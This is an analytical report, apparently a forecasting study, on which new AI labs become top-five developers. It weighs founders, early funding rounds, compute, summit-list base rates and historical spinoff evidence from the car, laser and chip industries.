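# Which New AI Labs Become Major Developers: The Evidence on Founders, Funding, Compute and Talent

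## What counts as a major AI developer and what a forecast must predict

A major AI developer is a company whose best general-purpose AI model ranks among the leading few in the world. Dozens of companies have tried to become one since OpenAI started in 2015, and most have not succeeded. In December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a handful of other firms are some way behind. People in the field call all these companies labs, even those with thousands of staff and products on sale.

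Investors and governments want to know which newer labs will join the leaders. Possible early signs include who the founders are, how much money they raise, how many chips they can get, and whether good researchers leave other jobs to join them. Whether any of these signs would have predicted which labs succeeded depends first on how we define success.

### What a lab builds and what it pays for

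A general-purpose AI model is a single piece of software that can write, answer questions, produce computer code, interpret images and do office tasks without being programmed for each separately. Developers make one by training a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Further training rewards useful answers and finished tasks. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time, so a model can lose that status within a year.

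A lab pays salaries to researchers and engineers, and it pays for experiments, full-size training runs, and serving its models to users. The experiments are mostly small training runs that test an idea before the lab tries it at full size. Apart from salaries, these costs are largely for compute, the computing power a lab uses to train, test and run its models.

Spending on compute is large and has grown fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a running set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter relaying accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34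 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, estimates that one gigawatt of new AI computing capacity costs about $50 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for the processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Compute and capital come up in every account of entry because a lab has to pay for its training run before it has a model to sell, and by the time it has one, the leaders are paying for a bigger run. A new lab therefore needs outside money early, and usually needs more soon after. But money and chips may not predict which labs succeed. If every serious entrant has raised a great deal, a large first round may be necessary for success and still be of very little use in predicting who will win.

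### Four tests of success

The most direct test of whether a developer is major is how good its models are. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines several benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) into its Intelligence Index. The September 2026 version gives 30% of the weight to agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out jobs with many steps, 30% to a general category that includes factual accuracy, 20% to coding and 20% to scientific reasoning. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions or answers private for 45% of the index by weight, which makes it harder for developers to train towards the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first that month with 53 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came fifth with 48. A second index, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale,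 so that models from different years can be compared even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

A second test is how much compute a lab uses. This tracks ambition well, but any fixed threshold becomes outdated. A budget that put Anthropic among the largest spenders in 2023 would cover about four days of its spending in late 2026. Outsiders also have to estimate the amounts, and nobody has done so for most small labs.

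The third test is revenue, which shows whether customers want what a lab makes. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although some Chinese models score close to the best American ones. Revenue therefore depends on price, market and business model as well as on the models themselves.

The fourth test is valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, which reflects their forecast of its future earnings. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), by the financial data firm PitchBook, estimates that Anthropic would need gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to be worth $965 billion. Anthropic had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed from the Record*. Investors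 at the $965 billion valuation were therefore counting on roughly eight to ten times that rate of sales within four years.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) shows how far the four can diverge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, and it has raised about $8 billion, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. About $5 billion of that is an investment by Nvidia. Neither company disclosed the amount; eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) takes the figure from Bloomberg. SSI is already a large AI company by valuation. Its compute is hard to assess because NVIDIA (2026) announced that the deal would raise SSI's capacity by an order of magnitude but did not say from what level. SSI has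 no product to sell, and it has no index score because it had released no model, paper or demonstration in the 29 months to late November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026).

### The top-five test

In this report, a company counts as a major developer from the date when its best model first puts it among the top five companies on a recognised capability index. Whether it stays there is a separate question. We use this test mainly because compute and early funding might predict success. If we also measured success by compute or valuation, we would learn almost nothing from finding that compute and funding predict it.

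The test counts companies rather than models because one company can hold several of the top places. FutureSearch noted that in August 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI held all five top places on the Artificial Analysis index, so only two companies would have qualified as major developers under a count of models. In its own forecasts, FutureSearch appears to compare new labs with the fifth-best model. That is a harder standard to meet, so it should produce later dates than a count of companies would.

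The choice of index matters too. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives company scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Six months later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked companies by its own index.

| Place | Arena votes, March 2026 (Stanford HAI) | Intelligence Index, September 2026 (Artificial Analysis) |
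|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2 | xAI | OpenAI |
| 3 | Google | Meta |
| 4 | OpenAI | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) |
| 5 | Alibaba | Moonshot |
| 6 | DeepSeek | Z.AI |
| 7 | | Google |

Only three companies are in the top five of both rankings. The rankings differ partly because each of these firms released, or could have released, new models between March and September, and partly because the methods differ. The order among the leaders is also less informative than it seems. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and the 22-point gap between first and fourth place in March implies that voters would prefer the top company's model about 53 times in 100. A company can also be in the top five without matching the best. Moonshot, a Chinese company, passes the top-five test, but every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that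 Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

The test's clearest weakness is that it cannot score a lab that releases nothing. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) adds a fallback under which such a lab passes if credible reporting and independent expert assessment establish that it has a frontier-class model. FutureSearch's precedent is Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders judged to be at the frontier although the public could not use it. This report adopts the same fallback, which is reasonable but depends heavily on the assessment being independent. When Nvidia announced its investment in SSI, Sutskever said the lab had research "worthy of scaling up". FutureSearch declined to treat the announcement as evidence of a frontier model, because an investor and supplier is not a neutral judge and a promising research direction is not a finished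 model.

Some labs would also fail because the index doesn't measure the kind of work they do. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and success at that might not show up at all in an index made up largely of text and coding tasks. For the years before such indices existed, including the early years of DeepMind and OpenAI, there is only the judgement of people who were following the field.

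### Founding waves and the leaders in December 2026

The first two labs with general AI as their stated aim were DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and was bought by Google in 2014, and OpenAI, which started in San Francisco in 2015. A second group followed between 2019 and 2021: Cohere in Canada, Zhipu (now Z.AI) in China, and Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. The third group came in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how large the market might be, with xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. The fourth group is the neolabs, which are research-led companies that raise large sums before they have a product. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) describes many of them as started by veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They include Reflection AI and SSI from 2024, Thinking Machines from early 2025, Ineffable Intelligence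 and AMI Labs from late 2025, and Discovery Loop from August 2026.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic leads with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the Intelligence Index when it came out in November, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Google has recovered from its low position in September by releasing several Gemini 4 models in quick succession. Models rarely stay in first place for long. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, but no later model had led for much more than three months when Epoch AI compared them. Which lab is first may therefore depend on the month, which is another reason to ask whether a lab reaches the top five.

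Five of the seven companies in the September ranking (OpenAI, Z.AI, Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot) began as independent start-ups in or after 2015, and none of the five was founded after 2023. The neolabs that have released models are still well behind. According to FutureSearch, Reflection AI's first model, released in October 2026, scored 30 on the Intelligence Index, when fifth place required 54. But most neolabs are less than three years old, so it is too early to count them as failures.

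### Two separate forecasts

"Which new labs will become major developers?" combines two questions: whether, when and by whom new labs will be founded, and which labs will grow once they exist. The evidence on founding concerns who leaves a job, who can raise money and who wants to run a company. There is much less evidence on how organisations grow, because few have succeeded.

A forecast that covers only existing labs leaves out part of the answer. Discovery Loop is on FutureSearch's list of six because Jeff Dean, a long-time leader of Google's AI research, founded it on the day the forecasts came out. A list from a day earlier would have had five names. The expected number of new major developers by some future date is

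(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) + n × q

where each p is the chance that one of the k existing labs gets there in time, n is the expected number of labs still to be founded, and q is the average chance for one of those. The q should usually be lower than the typical p, since a lab that does not exist yet has less time. With enough new foundings the second term can still be large.

A lab's founding date can be ambiguous. Kahn found in the British company register that George Rose, an entrepreneur and friend of the researcher David Silver, set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind. The company raised $1.1 billion in April, and by September six more people had the title of cofounder. A forecaster could defend November, January or April as the founding date. Anyone who studied the "founding team" in September would also have credited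 the lab's beginnings to people who joined after it raised the money.

The top-five test also makes each lab's chances depend on the others. With only five places, a new lab can get in only when another drops out. If the number of new labs doubles and turnover in the top five stays the same, the average new lab's chance falls by half, however good the new labs are.

### Base rates, likelihood ratios and selection effects

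We need three ideas from statistics to judge the evidence, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose fifty restaurants open in a city in one year and five are still in business a decade later. The **base rate** of survival is 5 in 50, or 10%, which is the sensible starting estimate for the next restaurant before we know anything specific about it.

Now suppose that 4 of the 5 survivors had a chef from a famous kitchen, and so did 18 of the 45 that closed. The trait occurs in 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures, which gives a **likelihood ratio** of 80/40, or 2. To apply it, turn the base rate into odds and multiply:

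odds with the trait = odds without that knowledge × likelihood ratio

The odds of survival were 5 to 45. Multiplying by 2 makes them 10 to 45, which is a probability of 10/55, or about 18%. Most survivors had a famous chef, but more than four in five restaurants with a famous chef still close, which people who look only at the survivors tend to miss.

A **selection effect** can hide a real advantage. A food writer might compare the five survivors with five well-known failures. Restaurants that close mostly become well known because they had a famous chef, so all five failures had one, compared with four of the five survivors. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.8, and a famous chef looks like a slight handicap. The same can easily happen with AI labs, since the failures people remember are the ones with celebrated founders or very large funding rounds.

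With only five successes, a single case can also change the ratio a lot. If one of the four famous chefs among the survivors had trained somewhere obscure, the ratio would have been 1.5. Multiplying the ratios for several traits is usually wrong. A well-known founder finds it easier to raise money and to hire, so fame, funding and early recruits are partly the same advantage, and multiplying all three ratios would count it more than once.

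## How many new labs became major developers, and whether early funding told them apart

To find a base rate, we need a list of labs made before anyone knew which would succeed. A list made from memory in December 2026 would include every success but only the most famous failures. The British government published two lists that avoid this problem, naming the companies that took part in AI summits in 2023 and 2024.

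### The seven startups at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would measure and limit the risks of their most capable models. The UK government named all 16 in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and described them as the most significant AI companies in the world. Nine were large corporations or state-backed organisations: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung, and two from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The other seven were startups building their own general-purpose models. The table gives these startups' places in the two company rankings from the background section.

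| Startup | Founded | Arena, March 2026 | Intelligence Index, September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 1st | 1st | Already a leader in May 2024 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 4th | 2nd | Already a leader in May 2024 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2023 | 2nd | 4th | Reached the top five later |
| Zhipu (now Z.AI) | 2019 | Below 6th | 6th | Missed by one place |
| Mistral | 2023 | Below 6th | Below 7th | Outside the top five |
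| Cohere | 2019 | Below 6th | Below 7th | Outside the top five |
| Inflection | 2022 | Below 6th | Below 7th | Outside the top five |

Google has climbed since September. If it now ranks above SpaceXAI and nothing else has changed, SpaceXAI is fifth and Moonshot sixth, so the results in the table still hold in December. A lab could have held a top-five place for a few weeks before 2026 without appearing in either ranking. Cohere probably held one on Arena in the spring of 2024, when few companies had a model close to GPT-4.

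Three of the seven startups therefore count as major developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already leaders when they signed, so nobody had to predict their rise. Of the other five, only xAI became a major developer. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which complicates counting it as a success. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on its Grok models have left since the purchase, as Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*.

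### The base rate and how far to trust it

One success in five is a base rate of 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. A 95% interval gives a rough idea of the range. The usual method for small samples is the Wilson interval, whose inputs are the observed share p (here 0.2), the number of cases n (here 5) and a constant z (1.96 for a 95% interval).

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.2 + 0.384) ÷ (1 + 0.768) = 0.33

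half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × √(0.032 + 0.038) ÷ 1.768 = 0.29

The interval runs from 0.33 − 0.29 to 0.33 + 0.29, or about 4% to 62%. It excludes little beyond near-certain success for a startup prominent enough to be at Seoul and, just barely, no real chance of success.

The 20% also depends on which labs we count and how we define success. MLex (2025) reported that Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the Seoul list in February 2025, which adds three startups. An older and wider list is the one the UK government published in October 2023 of everyone attending the summit at Bletchley Park in England. It includes Adept, Aleph Alpha, Conjecture, Imbue and Stability AI, none of which signed at Seoul. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies on that list, 18 of them large and established. Eleven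 were startups building general models or something close to them, although Stability AI was better known for images and Conjecture for safety research.

| Cohort | What counts as success | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Seoul startups | Top five in either 2026 ranking | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16–75% |
| Seoul, without OpenAI and Anthropic | Top five in either ranking | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4–62% |
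| Seoul, without OpenAI and Anthropic | Top six in either ranking | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12–77% |
| Seoul, without OpenAI and Anthropic | Top five and still independent | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0–43% |
| Seoul plus the 2025 signers, without OpenAI and Anthropic | Top five in either ranking | 1 of 8 | 13% | 2–47% |
| Bletchley, without OpenAI and Anthropic | Top five in either ranking | 1 of 9 | 11% | 2–43% |

Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic changes the rate most. Without them, the rate ranges from 0% to 40%, depending entirely on how we treat xAI and Z.AI. A looser definition of success would raise it further. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that holds a stake in Cohere, lists both Cohere and Mistral among the companies that have raised at least $1 billion in one round since the start of 2025. If a round of that size counted as success, three of the five companies would pass.

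The intervals reflect only chance variation in a small sample, and they are calculated as if one lab's result had no effect on another's, which is false when labs compete for five places. Officials also invited companies that already mattered, and no formula can correct for that selection. Even the Bletchley rate is therefore the chance for a prominent startup over about three years, and the average chance for a lab on the day it opens should be lower.

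The officials also missed Moonshot and DeepSeek, which neither signed at Seoul nor appeared on the Bletchley list. Fortune (2026) named both as exceptions to the difficulty young labs have in competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Moonshot was fifth on the September index. DeepSeek was sixth on Arena in March and had probably been in the top five a year earlier, after releasing its R1 model. So two or three startups have entered the top five since May 2024, and only one of them was among the seven startups that signed at Seoul.

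Other sources of names are worse for this purpose. Epoch AI's company database is careful and free to use, but it has no formal criteria for including a company and gives priority to those near the frontier or with large sales. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with seven companies. Nearly every company in such a database is there because it succeeded, so the data can show what successful labs earned and spent but not how many others tried.

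An automated search has the opposite fault. Keenable's *90 new AI labs in five years* (2026), a list compiled by software from web pages, puts 35 labs in 2022 and 2023. It counts 01.AI a second time under its Chinese name, Lingyiwanwu, dates Cohere to 2022 instead of 2019, includes a division of Amazon, and leaves out Magic and Conjecture. Many of the other entries make robots, voices or medicines, and only about 15 of the 35 were trying to build general-purpose models. Only xAI and Moonshot from those years were in the top five of either 2026 ranking, which would be 6% of the 35 or 13% of the 15. Almost half of the 90 entries are based on a single web page, so the list is useful for finding labs to check but can't give us a rate.

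### The size of the later wave

Far more labs are now trying. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, which have raised about $40 billion in total. It says they raised about seven times as much in the last year as OpenAI and Anthropic had raised before ChatGPT launched. That would put the neolabs' funding in the last year at roughly $37 billion, nearly all of their total. Radical puts funding for the neolabs pursuing general intelligence at $15 billion, so most of the $40 billion apparently went to labs with narrower aims.

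Radical has an interest in these numbers because a large and growing total makes the field look attractive to founders and to the people whose money it invests. It has invested in World Labs, Periodic Labs, Ricursive Intelligence and several other young AI companies, and it ends its account by asking neolab founders to get in touch. Radical also expects most neolabs never to reach the frontier, which is more believable because it is less flattering to the field.

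Dealroom, a startup data company, has a different count. It found that investors put $18.8 billion in the first part of 2026 into AI startups founded since the beginning of 2025, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Claw Times (2026), a news aggregator, attributes the figure to a CNBC report and adds that companies launched since 2024 raised $27.9 billion in 2025. The two amounts can't simply be added because they cover companies founded over different periods. Both include AI startups of every kind, including those that build products on other companies' models.

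Keenable also used its software to total the labs' funding. Its *27 AI labs founded since 2021 raised about $54.66B* (2026) attributes 77% of the money to five labs: xAI, SSI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI. That concentration is plausible, but the total is almost certainly far too low. Radical reports that the frontier labs alone have raised nearly $400 billion. Keenable's top five, which include Anthropic and xAI, account for only $42.25 billion, so both figures could be right only if OpenAI alone had raised about $350 billion.

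The Seoul base rate does not apply to neolabs. If each of the roughly 40 neolabs had a 20% chance, about eight would become major developers, but there are only five places. At the Bletchley rate of 11%, neolabs would take about four of the five. The pace of entry is a better guide. Two or three startups entered the top five in the two and a half years after May 2024. If the same number enter in the next two and a half years, and all of them are neolabs, the average neolab has a 5% to 8% chance. The real average is probably lower, because Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.AI and labs that do not exist yet are competing for the same places.

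### Early money and later rank

Only a few per cent of new labs become major developers, so a trait that identified the likely winners would be very valuable, and funding is the easiest trait to observe. The fairest test uses only what a lab raised in its first two years, before most labs have had time to succeed. The amounts below are rounded sums of the funding that six of the Seoul startups announced. Zhipu is missing because its early funding is hard to establish. OpenAI's figure is an upper limit. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the company later said that its non-profit had received only about $130 million in donations in total.

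| Startup | Raised in first two years | Top five in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $12 billion | Yes |
| Inflection | $1.5 billion | No |
| Mistral | $1.2 billion | No |
| Anthropic | $0.7 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | At most $0.13 billion | Yes |
| Cohere | $0.04 billion | No |

Taken at face value, early funding did not predict which labs succeeded. When each of the three successful labs is compared with each of the three others, the successful lab had raised more in five of the nine pairs, about what chance would produce.

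But the six labs started over eight years, during which the cost of a leading model rose enormously. OpenAI could do useful research in 2016 on a budget that would have bought xAI very little in 2024, so it is fairer to compare labs from the same wave. Anthropic raised far more than Cohere, which had started two years earlier, and xAI raised far more than Inflection or Mistral. In both waves, only the lab with the most early money reached the top five. This is weak evidence that early funding predicts success, because someone picking one lab at random from each wave would have chosen both winners one time in six.

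Two years is also too long a window for xAI, because half of its $12 billion arrived in December 2024, when its Grok-2 model had already been near the top of Arena in August. That half looks more like a result of xAI's success than a cause of it. The first $6 billion alone would still have put xAI well ahead of Inflection and Mistral.

Later funding totals have this problem on a much larger scale. According to Radical, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT, a little over 1% of the nearly $400 billion it now reports for the frontier labs. Most of the increase came after customers had started to pay. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* shows Anthropic's annualized revenue rising from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $5 billion in July, and OpenAI's rising from $5 billion to $13 billion by August. In May 2026, The Information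 reported that Anthropic was choosing investors to lead a round at a valuation of $900 billion. Total funding today is strongly correlated with model quality, in large part because investors fund labs whose models have already proved good.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of outside funding arriving after success. A Chinese hedge fund paid for its early work, and its models became competitive without venture capital. It raised ¥50 billion, roughly $7 billion, only in June 2026, in the round that topped AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026). A forecaster who ranked labs by outside investment in 2024 would have put DeepSeek last, because that measure excludes money from a rich parent.

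### What an announced round contains

The headline figure for a funding round is often more than the lab has received. For example, according to a press report cited in You and colleagues' database notes, OpenAI was to receive $10 billion of its $40 billion March 2025 round immediately and the rest by the end of the year, with the Japanese investor SoftBank providing three-quarters of the total. The database also records whether each round has closed or is still under discussion, since the press sometimes reports rounds before they close.

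When investors pay in stages, a lab can spend only what has arrived, so two labs that have each announced $1 billion may have very different budgets. Counting the full sum on the day of the announcement therefore overstates a lab's resources. Where later payments depend on results, the labs that collect the full amount are the ones that were already doing well, so the total eventually paid partly measures the success it is meant to predict. The safest figure for a forecast is the cash received by the forecast date, which private companies seldom publish.

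Investors also watch each other. Radical describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the "existence proofs" that venture capitalists cite when they back a new lab. It also finds that the same firms invest repeatedly, with Sequoia and Lightspeed among the most frequent investors. Nvidia has backed more of these companies than any venture firm has, but they spend much of the money on its chips, so its investments partly reflect its desire for more customers.

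Copying among investors can make a funding round much weaker evidence about a lab than it appears. Suppose one careful investor's decision to back a lab has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Five investors who each studied the lab separately would together give a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If one studied it and the other four copied the first, the ratio is still 1.5. Outsiders see the same five names and the same large round in both cases. When well-known funds compete to get into a deal within days, the second case is probably closer to the truth.

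### What a billion dollars signals now

A large early funding round may now be a weak sign of whether a lab will become a major developer. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab that started in late 2025, raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report of the October round. The lab, which has no product, wants to train models with less data and computing power and is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips.

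Flapping Airplanes may not be trying to become a major developer by our test. Asher Spector, one of its three founders, said that the company plans to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies. It could earn a lot that way, and satisfy its investors, without ever releasing a leading model, so at most part of its $6 billion valuation depends on reaching the top five.

Mirendil moved even faster. It launched in June 2026 with 20 researchers and engineers and $200 million, at a valuation of about $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). On 12 November it announced that it had raised another $1 billion (Mirendil, 2026). The round valued the company at $5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Google invested in the round and also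 supplies Mirendil with cloud computing, so some of Google's money may well come back as payment for chips.

Unlike many neolabs, Mirendil had a result to show. One researcher, directing AI agents, trained a coding model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months. The experiments and final training run together cost under $10 million, and agents wrote more than 99% of the code. Mirendil itself describes the model as competitive, but the result covers only coding, which makes up a fifth of the Intelligence Index. Mirendil sells this way of working through a system called Lor, which also runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the company depends partly on the labs it would have to overtake.

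If Mirendil's costs hold up, early funding becomes a worse predictor of which labs succeed, because a lab that can train a useful model for $10 million does not need $1 billion to enter the field, and neither do its rivals. Competing with the leaders for long would still take more than $1 billion. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach $1 billion. At Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, Mirendil's whole round would last about nine days.

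Both labs raised more within about a year than Anthropic did in its first two years. That would have made them stand out in 2022, but Radical counts eight neolabs in North America and Europe that have raised rounds of at least $1 billion since the start of 2025. Suppose that only one of 40 neolabs will reach the top five, and that it is one of those eight. The other seven are then 18% of the 39 failures, so the likelihood ratio is 5.6 and a lab with such a round has a 1 in 8 chance. The signal weakens as more labs raise this much, whatever their quality. If 20 of the 40 did, the ratio would fall to about 2 and the chance to 1 in 20. Assuming that the successful lab raised such a round is generous, since it may be one that never raised a billion dollars early on.

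Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil both announced their rounds while AI shares were falling. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Private investors kept funding startups. AlleyWatch counted $4 billion in notable American startup rounds, in all industries, for the week of Mirendil's announcement (*The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report*, 2026) and $9.5 billion for the week to 5 December. One or two large deals can change a weekly total sharply, so the increase does not show a trend.

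Private rounds also respond late to a fall in share prices, because investors agree the terms weeks or months before the announcement. Rojas notes that in September, before the worst of the fall, Mirendil was already reported to be seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. It got that valuation in November, so the fall had not yet lowered it. The neolabs will face a harder test when they need their next rounds. Most have little or no revenue, and if investors become cautious, many could run short of money in the same year. A forecast that treats the chances of 40 labs as independent would miss that risk.

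## Employees who left to found rivals in earlier industries

Only two or three startups have entered the top five since May 2024, which is too few to show whether a founder's former employer matters. Older industries had hundreds of entrants, whose outcomes are known. Economists have paid particular attention to spinoffs, which are companies founded by people who left an existing firm (the parent) in the same industry. Many neolabs are spinoffs whose parent is OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta.

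### Counts from four industries

*Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviews studies of the car, laser and disk drive industries. For each industry, researchers tried to list every firm that entered, including those that soon closed, and then traced where the founders had worked. The semiconductor figures below come from *Silicon Valley* (Klepper, 2007).

| Industry | Period of entry | Entrants traced | Share that were spinoffs |
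|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1895–1966 | 725 | 20% |
| Lasers | 1961–1994 | 465 | 17% |
| Disk drives | 1977–1997 | 153 | 26% |
| Semiconductors (larger firms only) | to 1986 | 92 | 74% |

The semiconductor share is not comparable with the others because it comes from a list of firms whose sales passed a threshold in 1974 or later, which leaves out most of the failures. The laser figure has a smaller problem. Klepper and Thompson count 69 laser spinoffs, which would be 15% of 465, so either the count or the percentage is wrong.

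Spinoffs did well in all four industries. In cars, they performed about as well as firms that already made related products, and much better than most entrants, which had no relevant experience. Thirteen car spinoffs produced leading makes, and 11 of them descended from four early leaders: Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick (which became the core of General Motors). In lasers, the two largest firms were spinoffs.

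The disk drive industry shrank its product five times, and each reduction opened a market in smaller computers. Klepper and Thompson say spinoffs pioneered all five, but the study they cite for this, *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004), reports four. Even four out of five is well above spinoffs' share of entrants, which was a quarter.

### Better parents had more and better spinoffs

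Successful firms produced more spinoffs. Car makers that were ever among the leaders each had about one spinoff every 11 years, while the others had one every 40 years. In semiconductors, firms that reached the top 20 had spinoffs at three times the rate of the rest, and Fairchild alone produced 24 of the 91 that Klepper identified. Size may explain much of this. The leading car makers were more than five times as large as the others, and the leading chip firms more than ten times, so the leaders had fewer spinoffs relative to their size. Klepper replies that founders were mostly senior people, and a firm with ten times the staff does not have ten times as many senior people.

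The spinoffs of leading firms were also more likely to become leaders themselves.

| Parent | Spinoffs | Became a leading producer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading car maker | 56 | 11 | 20% |
| Other car maker | 86 | 4 | 5% |
| Top-20 chip firm | 73 | 19 | 26% |
| Other chip firm | 18 | 2 | 11% |

For cars, 11 of the 15 successful spinoffs (73%) came from leading firms, compared with 45 of the 127 unsuccessful ones (35%), a likelihood ratio of 2.1. For chips, the ratio is only 1.2, and the difference in success rates is not statistically significant. Both of the successful chip spinoffs from lesser firms had founders who had earlier worked at a top-20 company, so a background at a leading firm was close to a requirement for success. But it was a poor way to choose between spinoffs, because most of the failures had it too.

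AI labs today look more like the chip firms. So many neolabs have founders from the same few companies that a background at OpenAI or DeepMind does little to distinguish one neolab from another, even if it would distinguish them from an unknown startup.

The success rates in the table also rest on too loose a definition of success for our purpose. A chip firm counted as a success if it reached the top 20 in any year, and the lists of leading car makes usually had 15 to 20 entries. Far fewer firms would have qualified if the cutoff had been the top five.

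### Ideas the parent turned down

Many of the best spinoffs were built on something the parent had considered and dropped. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects short histories of prominent cases. In 1906, the head of sales and the chief engineer at Olds proposed a new four-cylinder car. The owners withdrew support at the last minute, so the two left to make it elsewhere. Three years later their new company turned down their next design, a cheap rival to Ford's Model T, and they helped to found Hudson to build it. Spectra-Physics studied miniaturising a laser used in scanners but decided against it. One of its research managers left, co-founded Uniphase and developed hand-held scanners.

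Nine of the 13 leading car spinoffs came out of disagreements over which cars to make or how to run the firm. Five of the eight laser spinoffs that researchers examined closely developed a technology that the founders had worked on and the parent had declined to pursue. Clayton Christensen interviewed more than 60 disk-drive executives and concluded that the established firms had built prototypes of smaller drives but shelved them because existing customers were not interested.

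But these cases were chosen because they were prominent, and much of the evidence comes from the founders themselves. Nobody counted the spinoffs that failed because the parent had been right to reject their idea. We therefore know that many successful spinoffs began with a rejected idea, but not whether starting with one improves a spinoff's chances. A later study by King and Tucci also casts doubt on Christensen's account of the disk drive industry. It found that the more experienced firms were more likely to enter each new market, which suggests that the firms he described were not typical.

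Agarwal and colleagues tested a related idea on the whole disk drive industry. They scored each firm on its technology, measured by how much data its drives could store per square inch compared with the best on the market, and on how often it was early to sell a new drive size. A high score on either measure predicted more spinoffs. They concluded that firms strong in both had fewer spinoffs than firms strong in only one, because engineers who saw their work reach customers had less reason to leave. But their coefficients imply that a firm with the maximum score on both would have had only about 10% to 20% fewer spinoffs than a firm with the maximum on one and zero on the other, and this estimate is not very precise. Releasing research quickly may help an AI lab keep its people, but on this evidence it would not stop them from founding rivals.

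### What made people leave

Spinoffs were more common around changes of control. Klepper studied car firms that had at least one spinoff and were bought by a company outside the industry. Their spinoff rate was 0.152 a year from one year before the purchase to two years after, compared with 0.070 in other years. The rate rose similarly around purchases by other car makers, but that increase was not statistically significant. In Silicon Valley, chip firms had more spinoffs after an outside company bought them, after they hired a chief executive from elsewhere, and when their growth slowed. Jerry Sanders, Fairchild's head of marketing, left to found AMD in 1969 after clashing with a chief executive brought in from Motorola.

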